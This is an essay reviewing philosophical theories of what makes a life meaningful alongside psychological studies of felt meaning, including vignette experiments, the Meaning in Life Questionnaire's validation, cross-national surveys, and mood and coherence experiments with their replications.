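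The next two experiments come closest to Wolf's copyist, since one of the senseless activities was copying out the dictionary by hand. Participants thought fulfillment made even lives like this more meaningful. In one experiment, they rated the lives of people who collected rubber bands about as meaningful as those of wine connoisseurs. In the other, which had more participants and a wider variety of characters, sensible activities scored higher, but whether the activity was sensible mattered less than whether the person was fulfilled.

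Wolf could object that wine connoisseurship is a poor example of a worthwhile activity, because much of the benefit goes to the connoisseur. She could also say that participants were being polite, or they may have doubted the story. Someone told that a man finds deep fulfillment in rubber bands might assume that he has friends who collect them too, or that he knows something interesting about rubber. These are reasonable doubts about the size of the effect. But participants counted fulfillment toward meaning in all of these experiments, so a defender of the hybrid theory needs to explain a consistent pattern rather than one odd result.

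### Fulfilled by doing harm

Participants thought that morally good characters had meaningful lives even without fulfillment, and that immoral characters did not, even if they felt very fulfilled. One of Prinzing and colleagues' immoral characters funds terrorist killings, according to Huang (2020) in *Whose Life is More Meaningful*. Morality had a larger effect than fulfillment, but a fulfilled wrongdoer still scored higher than an unfulfilled one.

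People can credit the wrongdoer with fulfillment and still deny that his life is meaningful without contradicting themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they start from 4 on a seven-point scale, add 1 for fulfillment or subtract 1 for its absence, and add 2 for goodness or subtract 2 for wickedness. The good person then gets 7 if fulfilled and 5 if not, while the wicked person gets 3 or 1. Fulfillment raises either person's score by 2 points, but the wicked person's score stays below the middle of the scale. Prinzing and colleagues call this kind of model the "independent-additive theory". It leaves room for something like anti-meaning, since wickedness can cancel what fulfillment adds.

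| Life | Subjectivism | Hybrid theory | Purely objective theory | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled, pointless activity | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | More meaningful than without the fulfillment |
| Fulfilled, immoral | Meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful, but more so than without the fulfillment |
| Unfulfilled, morally good | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

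The purely objective theory matches participants' judgments of the wrongdoer and the unfulfilled good person, but it can't explain why fulfillment kept raising the ratings. Metz's theory does a little better because it allows pride and love to add meaning to worthwhile work, though not to a passion for rubber bands. Subjectivism easily explains the effect of fulfillment but has the most trouble with the terrorist's backer. A subjectivist could say that participants refused to call his life meaningful because they didn't want to praise him.

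### How much each part counts

Huang reports a related comparison in which 96 Americans each read about four people who differed in how much they contributed to society and how much they benefited personally. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each life was meaningful and that it was happy.

| Contribution to society | Personal benefit | Average meaning rating | Average happiness rating |
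|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6.11 | 6.01 |
| High | Low | 5.83 | 4.98 |
| Low | High | 4.21 | 5.32 |
| Low | Low | 3.53 | 3.52 |

A large contribution added 2.30 points of meaning when the person benefited little and 1.90 when they benefited a lot. Personal benefit added much less, 0.68 points when the person contributed little and 0.28 when they contributed a lot. This is weak evidence against hybrid theories, which would lead one to expect personal benefit to add more to the more worthwhile life, not less. Huang compared the lives in pairs, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.28 could be due to chance, or to a life already rated near 6 having little room to rise. Personal benefit, which includes pleasure and personal growth, is also not the same as feeling fulfilled. And each combination had only one story, so people may have been reacting to its details.

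Huang got a similar result by asking 94 other people about fifteen jobs. A job's benefit to society predicted its perceived meaningfulness more than three times as strongly as its benefit to the worker did (coefficients of 0.62 and 0.17). For happiness, the two mattered about equally.

In *What makes a life meaningful?* (2022), Fuhrer and Cova tested ideas from the philosophical debate. In their first study, which drew on Wolf's work, participants attributed more meaning to the lives of people who were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals, so they apparently cared about results as well as good intentions. In the second, which drew on one of Kauppinen's objections to Wolf, the order of events also affected participants' judgments. People can judge two lives containing the same events to be differently meaningful, depending on whether the events form a coherent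 whole. If so, they can't simply be adding up fulfillment, contribution and morality, because the order wouldn't change the total.

### Meaning or general approval?

Participants might be rating how much they approve of a person, regardless of what they are asked. Research on happiness gives some reason to suspect this. Yang (2025), in *Navigating Happiness and Meaning in Life*, describes a study that asked 100 adults what happiness means. Ninety-nine mentioned things like enjoying movies or spending time in nature, and only one mentioned kindness. Yet when people heard about someone who felt good every day, got everything they wanted and was very mean to others, most adults, and even children of four or five, said the person was not happy. If cruelty can lead people to deny that someone is happy, its effect on ratings of meaning may reveal little about meaning in particular.

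A large Japanese study raises the same worry. In *Evaluating others' well-being*, Saito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn Wikipedia articles about Japanese entertainers into about 1,200 fictional biographies. They asked 6,000 people to read six each and say whether the person described had a good life, a happy life and a meaningful life. The three answers were closely correlated (0.69 to 0.83). Everyone answered in the same order, with meaning last, which may have encouraged people to repeat their earlier answers.

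Still, career success and personal stability were more closely tied to happiness, while artistic and cultural contributions were more closely tied to meaning. A history of personal hardship lowered all three ratings, happiness most of all. The result for art suggests that Japanese respondents do not see contribution only as helping people in need. This fits Metz's and Kauppinen's views better than Stevenson's, although popular singers do benefit many listeners.

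Dutch respondents also distinguished meaning from happiness. Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, surveyed 2,608 working-age people from a panel drawn from the Dutch population register. Each respondent rated three fictional forty-year-olds, whose gender, family, job, dedication to work and income varied at random. Respondents rated lives with children as more meaningful but no happier, and lives with a high income as happier but no more meaningful. Of all the job sectors, healthcare and education raised the meaning ratings most, and finance raised them least. General approval of a person can't easily explain the results for children and income, because it would probably have raised both ratings.

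Unlike the study by Prinzing and colleagues, the Dutch and Japanese studies did not vary fulfillment and worth separately. They show that people in two other countries associate meaning with certain kinds of contribution, but not whether those people would consider a dictionary copyist's life more meaningful if he enjoyed it. In the Dutch vignettes, the closest thing to an attitude was dedication to work, which raised ratings of meaning and happiness by similar amounts.

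### Judging oneself and judging others

Wolf suspects that when people complain about their own lives, they are talking about experience, but when they praise other people's lives, they are talking about achievement. If she is right, people should weigh contributions to society heavily when rating strangers' lives and much less when rating their own.

Berendsen and colleagues also asked respondents to rate the meaning in their own lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 7.10. The results largely matched how respondents had rated fictional people. Parents reported more meaning than people without children, and workers in healthcare and education reported more than those in industry or finance, without being any happier. When respondents described in their own words what is important for a meaningful life, 53% mentioned helping others, 43% contributing to society, and only 13% enjoyment and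 good experiences.

This counts against a sharp division between the two standards, but it doesn't refute Wolf. A nurse may report a meaningful life because she values what she does for her patients, or because she finds the work absorbing and likes her colleagues. The average would be the same either way. People also choose their jobs, so those who already find life meaningful may be more likely to become nurses.

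Yang reports an experiment that avoids the problem of choice. People did a simple photo-identification task, some for a small personal reward and others to help develop machine learning for fighting a pandemic. Both groups were about equally happy, but those who thought they were helping with the pandemic found the task more meaningful. People seem to apply the same standard to themselves as to others, at least for a small task.

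*The Overlooked Self-Transcendent Nature of Meaning in Life* (2026), by Fuhrer and Cova, reports similar evidence about whole lives. People who saw themselves as having a positive impact on others rated their lives as more meaningful, even after the researchers took into account how purposeful, coherent and significant those people thought their lives were. When participants ranked definitions of meaning in life, having a positive impact on others was also among the most popular.

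Another difference is that readers of a vignette learn what the character has achieved, whereas people judging themselves have to work out what they have achieved and can get it wrong. George Bailey could have judged himself by the same standard as his neighbors and still given himself a 1. Someone who greatly overestimates her influence could rate herself too high. So even if everyone who answers a questionnaire is thinking about worth, their answers depend on what they *believe* they have contributed.

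Personal experience also affects how meaningful people think others' lives are. Dutch parents attributed twice as much meaning to having children as non-parents did. Women thought children added 0.15 points to the meaning in a man's life, while men thought they added 0.47. This disagreement persisted among parents. Fathers may know something about fatherhood that mothers don't, or they may want to believe that their sacrifices were worthwhile.

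Finance is a partial exception to the match between ratings of fictional workers' lives and workers' ratings of their own. Finance workers agreed with everyone else that fictional people in finance had less meaningful lives than people in most other sectors. But men in finance rated the meaning in their own lives 0.39 points higher than comparable men in industry did, even though respondents rated fictional workers in the two sectors about equally. Perhaps these men judge their own lives by something other than their sector's contribution, as Wolf would expect. The difference could also come from advantages the researchers didn't measure.

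### From usage to theory

Philosophers often support their theories by predicting how people will react to a case, and these predictions can be tested. The experiments on pointless activities give some support to both Taylor and Wolf, who disagreed about the drugged Sisyphus. People think fulfillment makes a life of pointless activity more meaningful, but in the larger experiment they also thought a more sensible activity would have made it more meaningful still. This matters particularly for Wolf, because her method starts from what people ordinarily believe.

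Average ratings can hide disagreement, however. For example, half the participants could be strict subjectivists, who give 6 to any fulfilled person and 2 to anyone else, and the other half strict objectivists, who give 6 to any useful person and 2 to anyone else. A person who is both fulfilled and useful would then average 6, a person who is only one of these would average 4, and a person who is neither would average 2. Fulfillment and usefulness would each seem to add 2 points, even though no participant thought both mattered. To rule this out, researchers have to look at how each participant rates several lives.

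One person may also use the word "meaningful" in two senses. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* calls these subjective and objective meaning, and gives the example of a depressed Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who showed that handwashing prevents deadly infections in maternity wards. If participants have both senses in mind and choose a rating in between, their ratings don't contradict a philosopher who is trying to explain only one sense.

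Philosophers could still disagree with even a clear and unanimous result. Stevenson could say that participants count fulfillment toward meaning because it is good for the person who has it, and that they confuse this benefit with meaning. The small effect of personal benefit in Huang's study fits this explanation fairly well. But a philosopher who sets aside too many ordinary judgments ends up talking about something other than what people call meaning. Fuhrer (2024), in the doctoral thesis *A Quest for a Meaningful Life*, questions philosophers' reliance on their own intuitions and recommends experiments to supplement philosophical argument, not replace it.

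Argument is still necessary because people can agree about what "meaningful" means and be wrong about what is good. In a slaveholding town two centuries ago, most free residents would probably have said that a contented, respected plantation owner had a meaningful life. They might have agreed with today's participants that wicked people don't have meaningful lives, but failed to see that he was wicked.

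## What meaning questionnaires ask and how they were validated

A researcher who concludes from a high questionnaire score that someone's life is meaningful assumes that the score reflects how meaningful the life feels, and that a life is meaningful if it feels meaningful. Psychologists have tested the first assumption for decades. The second is a form of subjectivism, which many of them build into their definitions of meaning.

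St Quinton and Trafimow (2025) point out in *Meaning in life research* that nobody can observe felt meaning directly, so researchers have to assume that questionnaire answers represent it. If people with high scores are no healthier than anyone else, felt meaning may do nothing for health, or the questionnaire may have measured it badly.

### From the Purpose in Life test to the MLQ

In 1964, Crumbaugh and Maholick published the first well-known scale, the Purpose in Life test, for use with patients. They based it on the work of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who argued that people have an innate drive to find meaning. The test has twenty items, each with its own pair of endpoints. For example, respondents place their lives between "completely routine" and "always exciting", or between wishing they had never been born and wanting to "live nine more lives just like this one".

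Many of these items also measure something other than meaning. The nurse who looks after a sick parent might find her days routine but meaningful, and the test would lower her score. Steger, Frazier and colleagues, in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, cite earlier studies in which scores on the test correlated 0.78 with positive emotions and −0.78 with negative ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) A test that tracks mood so closely can hardly show whether meaning and mood are different. Morgan and Farsides (2009), in *Measuring Meaning in Life*, add that some items reflect particular values, such as responsibility and productivity. When they built their own scale, they dropped one item because it seemed to favor Protestant values.

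Later scales fixed some of these problems. Battista and Almond's Life Regard Index (1973) let people define meaning for themselves, but it still had an item about getting "so excited by what I'm doing" that they find new energy. Antonovsky's Sense of Coherence scale (1987) had a part on meaningfulness, but he designed the whole scale to measure how well people cope and advised against using that part alone. Carol Ryff's purpose scale (1989) has items such as "Some people wander aimlessly through life, but I am not one of them."

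Steger and colleagues published the Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ) in 2006. They wanted a short scale that didn't mention moods. They wrote 83 statements, discarded those that were unclear or referred to emotions, and gave the remaining 44 to 151 students. The answers fell into two main groups, one about having meaning and the other about searching for it. After a further test with 154 students, they kept five statements of each kind. According to King and Hicks in *The Science of Meaning in Life* (2021), the presence subscale, which contains the five statements about having meaning, has become the most widely used measure of meaning in life.

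Many psychologists now divide felt meaning into three parts: coherence (life makes sense), purpose (life has aims), and mattering or significance (life makes a difference and is worth living). The MLQ mixes them. Costin and Vignoles (2020), in *Meaning is about mattering*, note that three of the five presence items mention purpose and another is about understanding. A study finding that coherence predicts MLQ scores may therefore be partly circular.

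Costin and Vignoles measured people's senses of purpose, coherence and mattering separately from their overall judgments of meaning. They surveyed 168 students and 442 online respondents twice, a month apart. In both groups, only the sense of mattering predicted how meaningful people later judged their lives to be. This fits the evidence that ordinary people associate a meaningful life with helping others. But a sense of mattering is still a feeling, and someone whose life matters to others can lack it, as George Bailey does in *It's a Wonderful Life* on the night he wants to die.

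### One respondent's score

The MLQ's instructions ask people to think about what makes their lives "feel important and significant to you". The form, *Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (2006), adds that these are "very subjective questions" with no right or wrong answers. Respondents then rate each statement from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). The man who copies out *War and Peace* might answer the presence items like this:

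| Presence item | His answer | Points | What the item is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I understand my life's meaning. | 5 | 5 | Understanding |
| 4. My life has a clear sense of purpose. | 7 | 7 | How clear his purpose is |
| 5. I have a good sense of what makes my life meaningful. | 6 | 6 | Knowing the sources of meaning |
| 6. I have discovered a satisfying life purpose. | 6 | 6 | Satisfaction with a purpose |
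| 9. My life has no clear purpose. | 1 | 7 | Lack of a clear purpose |
| Total | | 31 | |

Item 9 is reversed, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 8. Totals range from 5 to 35. The American students in the validation studies averaged about 24, so the copyist scores well above them.

None of the five items is about whether his purpose is worth pursuing or whether anyone benefits from it. Items 1 and 5 come closest, because nobody can understand a meaning that isn't there. If an objectivist is right about the copyist, his rating of 5 on item 1 is strictly speaking a mistake. But he has read in the instructions that there are no wrong answers and that he should consider what *feels* significant to him. Even if Kauppinen is right that people who wonder about meaning care about more than a feeling, the MLQ directs their attention to the feeling.

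Some other questionnaires do include items about worth. Morgan and Farsides wrote the item "My life is worthwhile", and one of Ryff's items is "My daily activities often seem trivial and unimportant to me." In one survey, more than 7,000 older adults in the United Kingdom reported to what extent they felt that the things they did were worthwhile. Answers to such questions can distinguish the nurse from a copyist who enjoys his work but admits that it is trivial, but not from one who believes that the world needs another handwritten copy of Tolstoy.

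### Why the designers left worth out

Frankl held that no single meaning fits everyone's life, and Steger and colleagues took a similar view. They defined meaning as the sense people make of their existence and the significance they feel it has, so that respondents could use their own criteria. The Purpose in Life test seemed to give higher scores to people with particular values, which Steger and colleagues also wanted to avoid.

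To check this, they had students rank ten kinds of value, including power, hedonism, tradition and benevolence. The rankings were not significantly related to presence scores. A student who put power first was about as likely to score high as one who put benevolence first.

Steger and colleagues take this as evidence that the scale works. An objectivist might reply that a life devoted to power is often less worthwhile than one devoted to helping people, and that a measure of meaning should reflect that difference. Both points are reasonable. A measure of felt meaning shouldn't score people higher for having admirable values, but this also means it can't show whether their devotion is misplaced. The check is limited, though, because ranking ten words doesn't show how students spend their time.

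Heintzelman and King (2014), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful*, go further and call meaning in life "by definition, a subjective state". They quote the psychologist Eric Klinger, who argued that we can't infer how meaningful a person's life is "just from knowing his or her objective circumstances". Wolf could agree with Klinger, since on her theory a life also needs the right kind of attachment. His claim implies that circumstances are not enough to make a life meaningful, but they could still be relevant. Psychologists can define what they are studying, but their definition can't settle whether the copyist's life is meaningful in the sense that interests philosophers.

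Schlegel and Hicks argue that when one person finds journalism meaningful and another can't imagine feeling fulfilled by it, modern societies have no agreed guidelines for saying who is right. People therefore have to decide by asking whether a career fits who they really are. This is good advice for choosing between journalism and teaching, which are both worth doing, but less helpful for choosing between journalism and copying out novels, where fit isn't the only issue.

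Costin and Vignoles note that objective criteria for meaning in life are hard to define and that people who report more meaning tend to have better health, so it is useful to know what people base their judgments on. Those bases, they write, "may or may not coincide" with what philosophers propose. This leaves open what makes a life objectively meaningful, which seems right for a questionnaire that doesn't ask about it.

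Psychologists acknowledge that leaving worth out of meaning questionnaires has consequences. King and Hicks report that people with right-wing authoritarian views tend to say their lives are more meaningful, mainly because they feel they matter. King and Hicks suggest that even harmful worldviews may be hard to give up because they fill people's lives with meaning. By "meaning" they mean the feeling, so they are not endorsing such views, but readers who miss the definition could easily think they are.

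### Samples, reliability and stability

The MLQ's first respondents were nearly all American students, most of them white, with an average age of around 20. Steger and colleagues used two groups' answers to select the items, then tested the finished scale on 400 more students and on a smaller group that answered it twice.

Alpha, a standard measure of reliability, is high when people who agree with one item on a scale also tend to agree with the others. For the presence scale it was between 0.81 and 0.86, which psychologists consider good. But a scale made up of one question worded five ways would also have a high alpha, and items 4 and 9 of the presence scale are almost the same statement, except that one has a "no" added.

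Scores on the presence scale were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between people's first answers and their answers a month later. The scale therefore measures more than a passing state, though some people's scores changed a good deal, and moods can affect the answers. The correlations were higher for the older scales, at 0.86 for the Purpose in Life test and 0.87 for the Life Regard Index.

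The MLQ's main advantage is that it overlaps less with measures of general well-being. Its average correlation with life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism was 0.44, compared with 0.70 for the Purpose in Life test and 0.68 for the Life Regard Index. It correlated with those two scales at between 0.58 and 0.74, so it seems to measure much of what they have in common while reflecting less general well-being.

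People may also exaggerate to look good. Steger and colleagues gave 271 students a test of the need for social approval, which asks about flattering claims that hardly anyone can truthfully make. Results on this test did not correlate significantly with presence scores (−0.08). Heintzelman and King cite correlations of 0.33 and 0.37 for the Purpose in Life test, so the newer scale seems better in this respect too. But St Quinton and Trafimow mention that rating one's own life low is uncomfortable, so people may fool themselves into higher scores even when they aren't trying to impress the researcher. The two also cite a study in which ordinary people did not associate comprehension or significance with meaning in life, so respondents and psychologists may understand the term differently.

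### What friends and relatives can confirm

Steger and colleagues also asked people who knew the participants well, such as friends, parents and siblings, to fill in the scales. Of the 149 students who began the study, 70 completed both rounds and had forms returned by at least three informants. The informants' presence scores correlated at 0.28 with the students' first answers and at 0.39 with their answers a month later. The squares of these correlations, about 8% and 15%, are the shares of the variation in one set of scores that the other can predict.

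Agreement was higher on the Purpose in Life test (0.43) and the Life Regard Index (0.50), perhaps because friends can see whether someone is excited or gloomy. Agreement on the MLQ was modest, but it suggests that the students weren't answering at random or circling high numbers out of habit, and that felt meaning shows to some extent in how people talk and behave.

However, the instructions told informants to answer as they thought their friend or relative would, not to give their own opinions. Suppose the copyist's sister thinks he is wasting his life but knows that he is delighted with it. If she follows the instructions, she gives him a high score. Her agreement with him confirms his delight, but the data don't include her own opinion of copying.

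Researchers could ask informants for their own opinions instead, as Schlegel and Hicks recommend. They suggest that informants are probably accurate to the extent that they agree with one another. But informants can also agree because they all made the same mistake. The participant chooses his informants, who usually like him, often share his values, and may get their information from him. For example, the clerk who loves filling in timesheets that somebody shreds unread has told his wife for years how much the company relies on them, and his two closest colleagues fill in timesheets themselves. All three might sincerely rate his life as highly meaningful without knowing that the timesheets are shredded.

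Informants can also be right when the person is wrong. On George Bailey's worst night in *It's a Wonderful Life*, his wife and mother would have given his life the highest rating, and he would have given it the lowest. A correlation between self-ratings and informant ratings can show this kind of disagreement, but not who is right. Settling that requires looking at what George did for the town.

### The trouble with high scores

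Even as a measure of feeling, the presence scale works less well for people who find their lives very meaningful. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (2016) examined the answers of 601 adults from South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, using a model that places people and items on a single line. It found that the presence items were insensitive at high levels of felt meaning, where most of the respondents were. The items worked like easy arithmetic questions, which help to distinguish weak students from average ones but not good students from excellent ones, who all get them right.

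A person who is fairly content with her purpose may get a score similar to that of someone who would die for his. Because the scale would fail to distinguish among high scorers, it could also hide a relationship between felt meaning and health.

Item 9, which is reverse-scored, fitted poorly with the others, perhaps because some people overlook the "no" in it. Removing it improved the scale in some respects but made it even less suitable for high scorers. The scale matched its respondents much better once the analysis also merged several of the lower answers, such as "absolutely untrue" and "mostly untrue". Telling very high scorers apart would still require new items that are harder to agree with.

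People with the same overall level of felt meaning also tended to answer items 1, 4 and 9 differently if they lived in different countries. The analysis found no such differences between men and women, age groups or levels of education. But in a larger sample from the same international project, with 3,867 adults in 17 countries, the presence scale without item 9 worked similarly enough across countries to allow approximate comparisons, though the search scale varied more.

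### Comparing countries

The broadest comparison comes from a 2007 Gallup poll of 137,678 people in 132 nations, which Heintzelman and King describe. Gallup asked, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" On average, 91% of people in a country said yes. At least 90% did so in places as different as Cuba, Malawi, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and the United States. Hong Kong, Slovenia, Japan and France were among the lowest, but even there over 60% said yes.

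Oishi and Diener analyzed these data and found that people in poor nations have a greater sense of meaning than people in rich ones. But King and Hicks, citing American data, note that people with higher incomes and status tend to report *more* meaning, so the difference between nations doesn't show that poverty makes individuals feel that their lives are meaningful. Both findings can be true because countries differ in many ways besides wealth. Religion is one plausible explanation, since religious people tend to report more meaning.

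A yes-or-no question also can't measure how meaningful people find their lives, and a country's ranking can depend on which scale is used. Heintzelman and King report that 336 Japanese adults averaged 5.13 out of 7 on the Purpose in Life test, well above the midpoint of 4. On the MLQ presence scale, 982 Japanese respondents averaged 3.94, slightly below the midpoint. Differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap.

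Even perfectly comparable scores would only rank countries by how meaningful people feel their lives are. If 95% of people in one country and 65% in another say their lives have an important purpose, the second country may have more people who doubt themselves, or who use the word "important" more strictly. The figures don't show whether nurses, teachers and parents there do less good.

### Is life "pretty meaningful"?

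Heintzelman and King used the poll as part of a larger argument that life is "pretty meaningful". Many psychologists have described meaning as both essential to human life and rare. Heintzelman and King think it can't be both, because anything people need to survive must be common. They collected average scores from published research and several large surveys. On the MLQ presence scale, 27,635 people averaged 4.56 out of 7, and only 10 of 122 group averages fell below the midpoint. On the Purpose in Life test, 8,069 people averaged 5.14, and even hospitalized alcoholics averaged 4.47.

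The label overstates some of these scores. On the MLQ, 4 means "can't say true or false" and 5 means "somewhat true", and the average score was roughly halfway between them. Some of the survey measures were also weak. Two national surveys measured purpose with three items whose alphas were only 0.33 and 0.37, which means that people who agreed with one item often disagreed with another. Still, so many groups scored above the midpoint on so many measures that it is hard to argue that most people find their lives meaningless.

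In reply, Jeffery and Shackelford, in *Life Seems Pretty Meaningful* (2015), suggest calling whatever these scales measure "X". They accept that X is common and think this is good news, but they object that hardly anyone had denied it. The psychiatrist Irvin Yalom, whom Heintzelman and King cite as a skeptic, held that life has no intrinsic meaning but that healthy people find ways to give it some, so finding that X is common doesn't contradict him. Jeffery and Shackelford think Heintzelman and King's article seems exciting only to readers who take it as evidence that life really has meaning.

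If we replace "meaning" with "X", the claim "Most people have a fair amount of X" is still well supported, but nobody would take it as an answer to Wolf or Metz. Jeffery and Shackelford do not side with these philosophers, however. They define intrinsic meaning as the essential reason for a person's existence, and say that most scholars consider this idea incoherent. Wolf and Metz think a meaningful life requires worthwhile activity rather than such a reason, and this activity could exist even if nobody was born for a purpose. Jeffery and Shackelford separate perceived meaning from intrinsic meaning but leave out this third possibility.

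The psychologists Fowers and Lefevor also objected. In *The Inescapability of Intersubjectivity in Meaning* (2015), they argue that a purely subjective theory is only one approach and creates serious difficulties, and that an adequate account of meaning must include what people share with one another. Heintzelman and King responded to the critics in *Self-reports of meaning in life matter* (2015).

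In their original article, they had already considered the possibility that people are "simply kidding themselves". They answered that all meaning in life is an illusion if existentialists such as Albert Camus are right, and left it to others to decide whether people should lose an illusion that seems to do them good. Their answer leaves out the more ordinary case in which some people are wrong about their lives and others are right, as when only one of the nurse and the copyist is deluded.

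Heintzelman and King also accuse critics of a double standard. They suspect nobody would have questioned the scales if the averages had been low. They mention an article in *The Atlantic* that treated the 60% of Americans who were happy as good news, but the 60% who had found a satisfying purpose as cause for alarm. This is a fair criticism of people who reject the scores only because they are high. It doesn't affect the objection based on objective worth, which applies equally to low scores. If most people had scored 2, an objectivist would still have to ask how many of them, like George Bailey, had more meaningful lives than they believed.

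### Looking beyond the questionnaire

Steger and colleagues, who designed the MLQ, sometimes judge lives from the outside themselves. To explain why a person might have a meaningful life and still be searching for meaning, they suggest Gandhi, Malcolm X and Dietrich Bonhoeffer as examples. None of these men filled in the questionnaire, so Steger and colleagues presumably inferred that their lives had great purpose from what is publicly known about them. Wolf says people do the same when they think of someone else's meaningful life.

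A few lines of research look more systematically for outside signs of meaning. One is on generativity, Erik Erikson's term for a concern with establishing and guiding the next generation. Costin and Vignoles cite research in which highly generative people were more likely to tell life stories that involved noticing other people's suffering, turning bad situations into good outcomes, and committing to goals that benefit others. Researchers can code such stories by marking which themes occur in each one.

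Coded stories bring researchers closer to questions of worth than the MLQ does, because a reader can see what the storyteller cares about. But they are still self-reports. A man may describe how his drinking years taught him to help young people and leave out the son who no longer speaks to him. On Metz's theory, the woman who gave up drugs and became a counselor gains meaning because one period of her life really led to the other. Someone who invented the same story would gain nothing, though a coder would score both stories the same. A researcher could learn more about the man's story by asking the young people whether anyone had helped them.

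King and Hicks briefly address the question "Are There Objective Cues to the Meaningful Life?" in their review. They report that people's own ratings of meaning agree to some extent with those of peers and observers, and that people who report more meaning strike others as more socially appealing. They then ask which cues the observers are using. An "objective cue" here is something another person can notice, such as a warm manner or an energetic voice. Both the nurse and the copyist could have these, so the cues would be signs of felt meaning and not of objective worth.

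Schlegel and Hicks propose asking whether people with high scores talk less about themselves and are more likely to help someone in need. They wrote in 2016 that studies of meaning had rarely used such behavioral data. If high scorers did help more, their scores would be some evidence that their lives are worthwhile, as well as that they feel meaningful, though there would be many exceptions.

Most of the outcomes researchers have studied concern the respondents' own welfare. In the British survey, older people who felt that the things they did were worthwhile had faster walking speeds over the next four years, drank less, and were less likely to divorce. These are good reasons to take the feeling seriously. To find out whether those activities were actually worthwhile, researchers would also have to study the people the respondents did them for.

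## Experiments that change felt meaning without changing the life

Experiments can show what affects meaning scores by changing something small and checking whether the scores change. Psychologists have put students in a good mood, shown people photographs of trees and given volunteers LSD, then asked how meaningful something felt. If they assign people to groups at random, the lives in each group should be about equally meaningful on average, and a few minutes in a laboratory can't change what anyone has done for their parents or patients. So if one group rates its lives as more meaningful, the difference must come from the feeling or the report, at least on theories that require objective worth.

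### A happy story

King, Hicks and colleagues (2006), in *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, report six studies of mood. In a survey of 568 students, good mood predicted felt meaning better than the students' views of their goals did. In a diary study, people rated their mood and how meaningful the day was each day, and later rated the meaning in their lives as a whole. Good mood during the diary period predicted the later ratings better than the daily ratings of meaning did.

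These correlations don't show whether good moods make life feel meaningful or a sense of meaning improves mood, so King and colleagues also tried to change people's moods. They had 194 first-year students read one of three stories and write about it for three minutes. In the happy story, the reader finds a lost child in a park and becomes a hero. In the sad one, the reader runs a yellow light and kills a baby in a crash. The neutral story describes a student's plans for the day. The students then rated three statements such as "My personal existence is very purposeful and meaningful." Before rating them, half read a note warning that the story might have affected their mood, and that moods can affect how people think about their lives.

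Students who had read the happy story rated their lives as more meaningful than the other students did, unless a note reminded them that the story could have affected their mood. Hicks and King (2007) describe a simple explanation: people use their mood as information when they judge whether their lives are meaningful, and they discount it when reminded that it has another source. If good moods had helped the students notice real connections in their lives, the reminder shouldn't have mattered. An older experiment found the same pattern for life satisfaction, which people rated higher on sunny days unless something drew their attention to the weather.

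The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Each of the six groups had only about 32 students, and the combination of story and note explained less than 4% of the variation in ratings. King and colleagues report a significant overall effect of mood, but their figures (F = 2.73) give a p-value of about 0.07 by the conventional test, just short of significance. The happy story may also have affected more than mood. Imagining that you rescued a child could remind you that you matter to others, and a sense of mattering predicts felt meaning.

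Another of the experiments, with 42 students, suggests that felt meaning may change without a change of mood. Students exposed to positive emotion words scored higher on meaning than those exposed to neutral words (14.25 against 11.34, or about 0.6 standard deviations). The difference remained after King and colleagues took mood into account.

### Trees in seasonal order

Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013), in *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, tested whether order in people's surroundings makes their lives feel more meaningful. In two of their four experiments, people looked at sixteen photographs of trees and rated the contrast and main color of each. Some saw the seasons in a repeating pattern, and others saw the same photographs in random order. In the other two experiments, people saw groups of three words, some with a hidden link ("coin, quick,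 spoon" all go with "silver") and others with none.

In all four experiments, the people who saw orderly material reported more meaning in life. The difference was 0.37 standard deviations in the larger tree experiment, which had 137 participants, and 0.44 in the larger word experiment, which had 169. Mood didn't seem to explain the difference, since the photographs had no effect on people's mood.

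Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016), in *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, repeated these two experiments with the original materials and more people, after registering their plans in advance. The 478 people in the tree experiment gave these average ratings, out of 7:

| Order of the photographs | Average meaning in life |
|---|---|
| Natural seasons, repeating | 4.80 |
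| Unnatural order, repeating | 4.68 |
| Random | 4.64 |

The difference between the patterned and random orders was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. In the word experiment, with 291 people, those who saw linked words scored slightly *lower* (4.68 against 4.83), which could also be due to chance. Ratner and Burrow had already tried variations on the tree experiment three times and found no effect.

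Ratner and colleagues caution that one failed replication doesn't refute the original result. When they combined all six experiments, they found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, but the original four account for nearly all of it. The new experiments deserve more weight because they were much larger, and because Ratner and colleagues calculate that three of the original four had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size they reported. If looking at trees in order affects felt meaning at all, the effect is probably very small.

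Mood did correlate strongly with felt meaning in the new data. People whose mood was one point better on a seven-point scale rated the meaning in their lives 0.43 points higher in one experiment and 0.56 points higher in the other. These correlations don't establish that better mood caused the higher ratings.

People also encounter order in their daily routines. In the talk *Meaning in Everyday Life*, Heintzelman cites experiments, correlational studies and experience sampling (which asks people about their lives as they go about their day) as evidence that routine contributes to felt meaning. An effect of routine is more plausible than an effect of sixteen photographs, because a routine is part of a person's life. But a steady routine doesn't show that a life is objectively meaningful, since the man who copies out *War and Peace* all day has one too.

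### Signal or by-product?

Heintzelman, Trent and King interpret felt meaning as a signal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Encountering Connections May Make Life Feel More Meaningful*, they believe it connects people to the world and helps them survive by letting them detect when the world makes sense. On this view, felt meaning can be wrong in the way eyesight can. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people are still right to trust their eyes most of the time. So an experiment that produces a mistaken feeling of meaning doesn't show that the feeling is usually unreliable.

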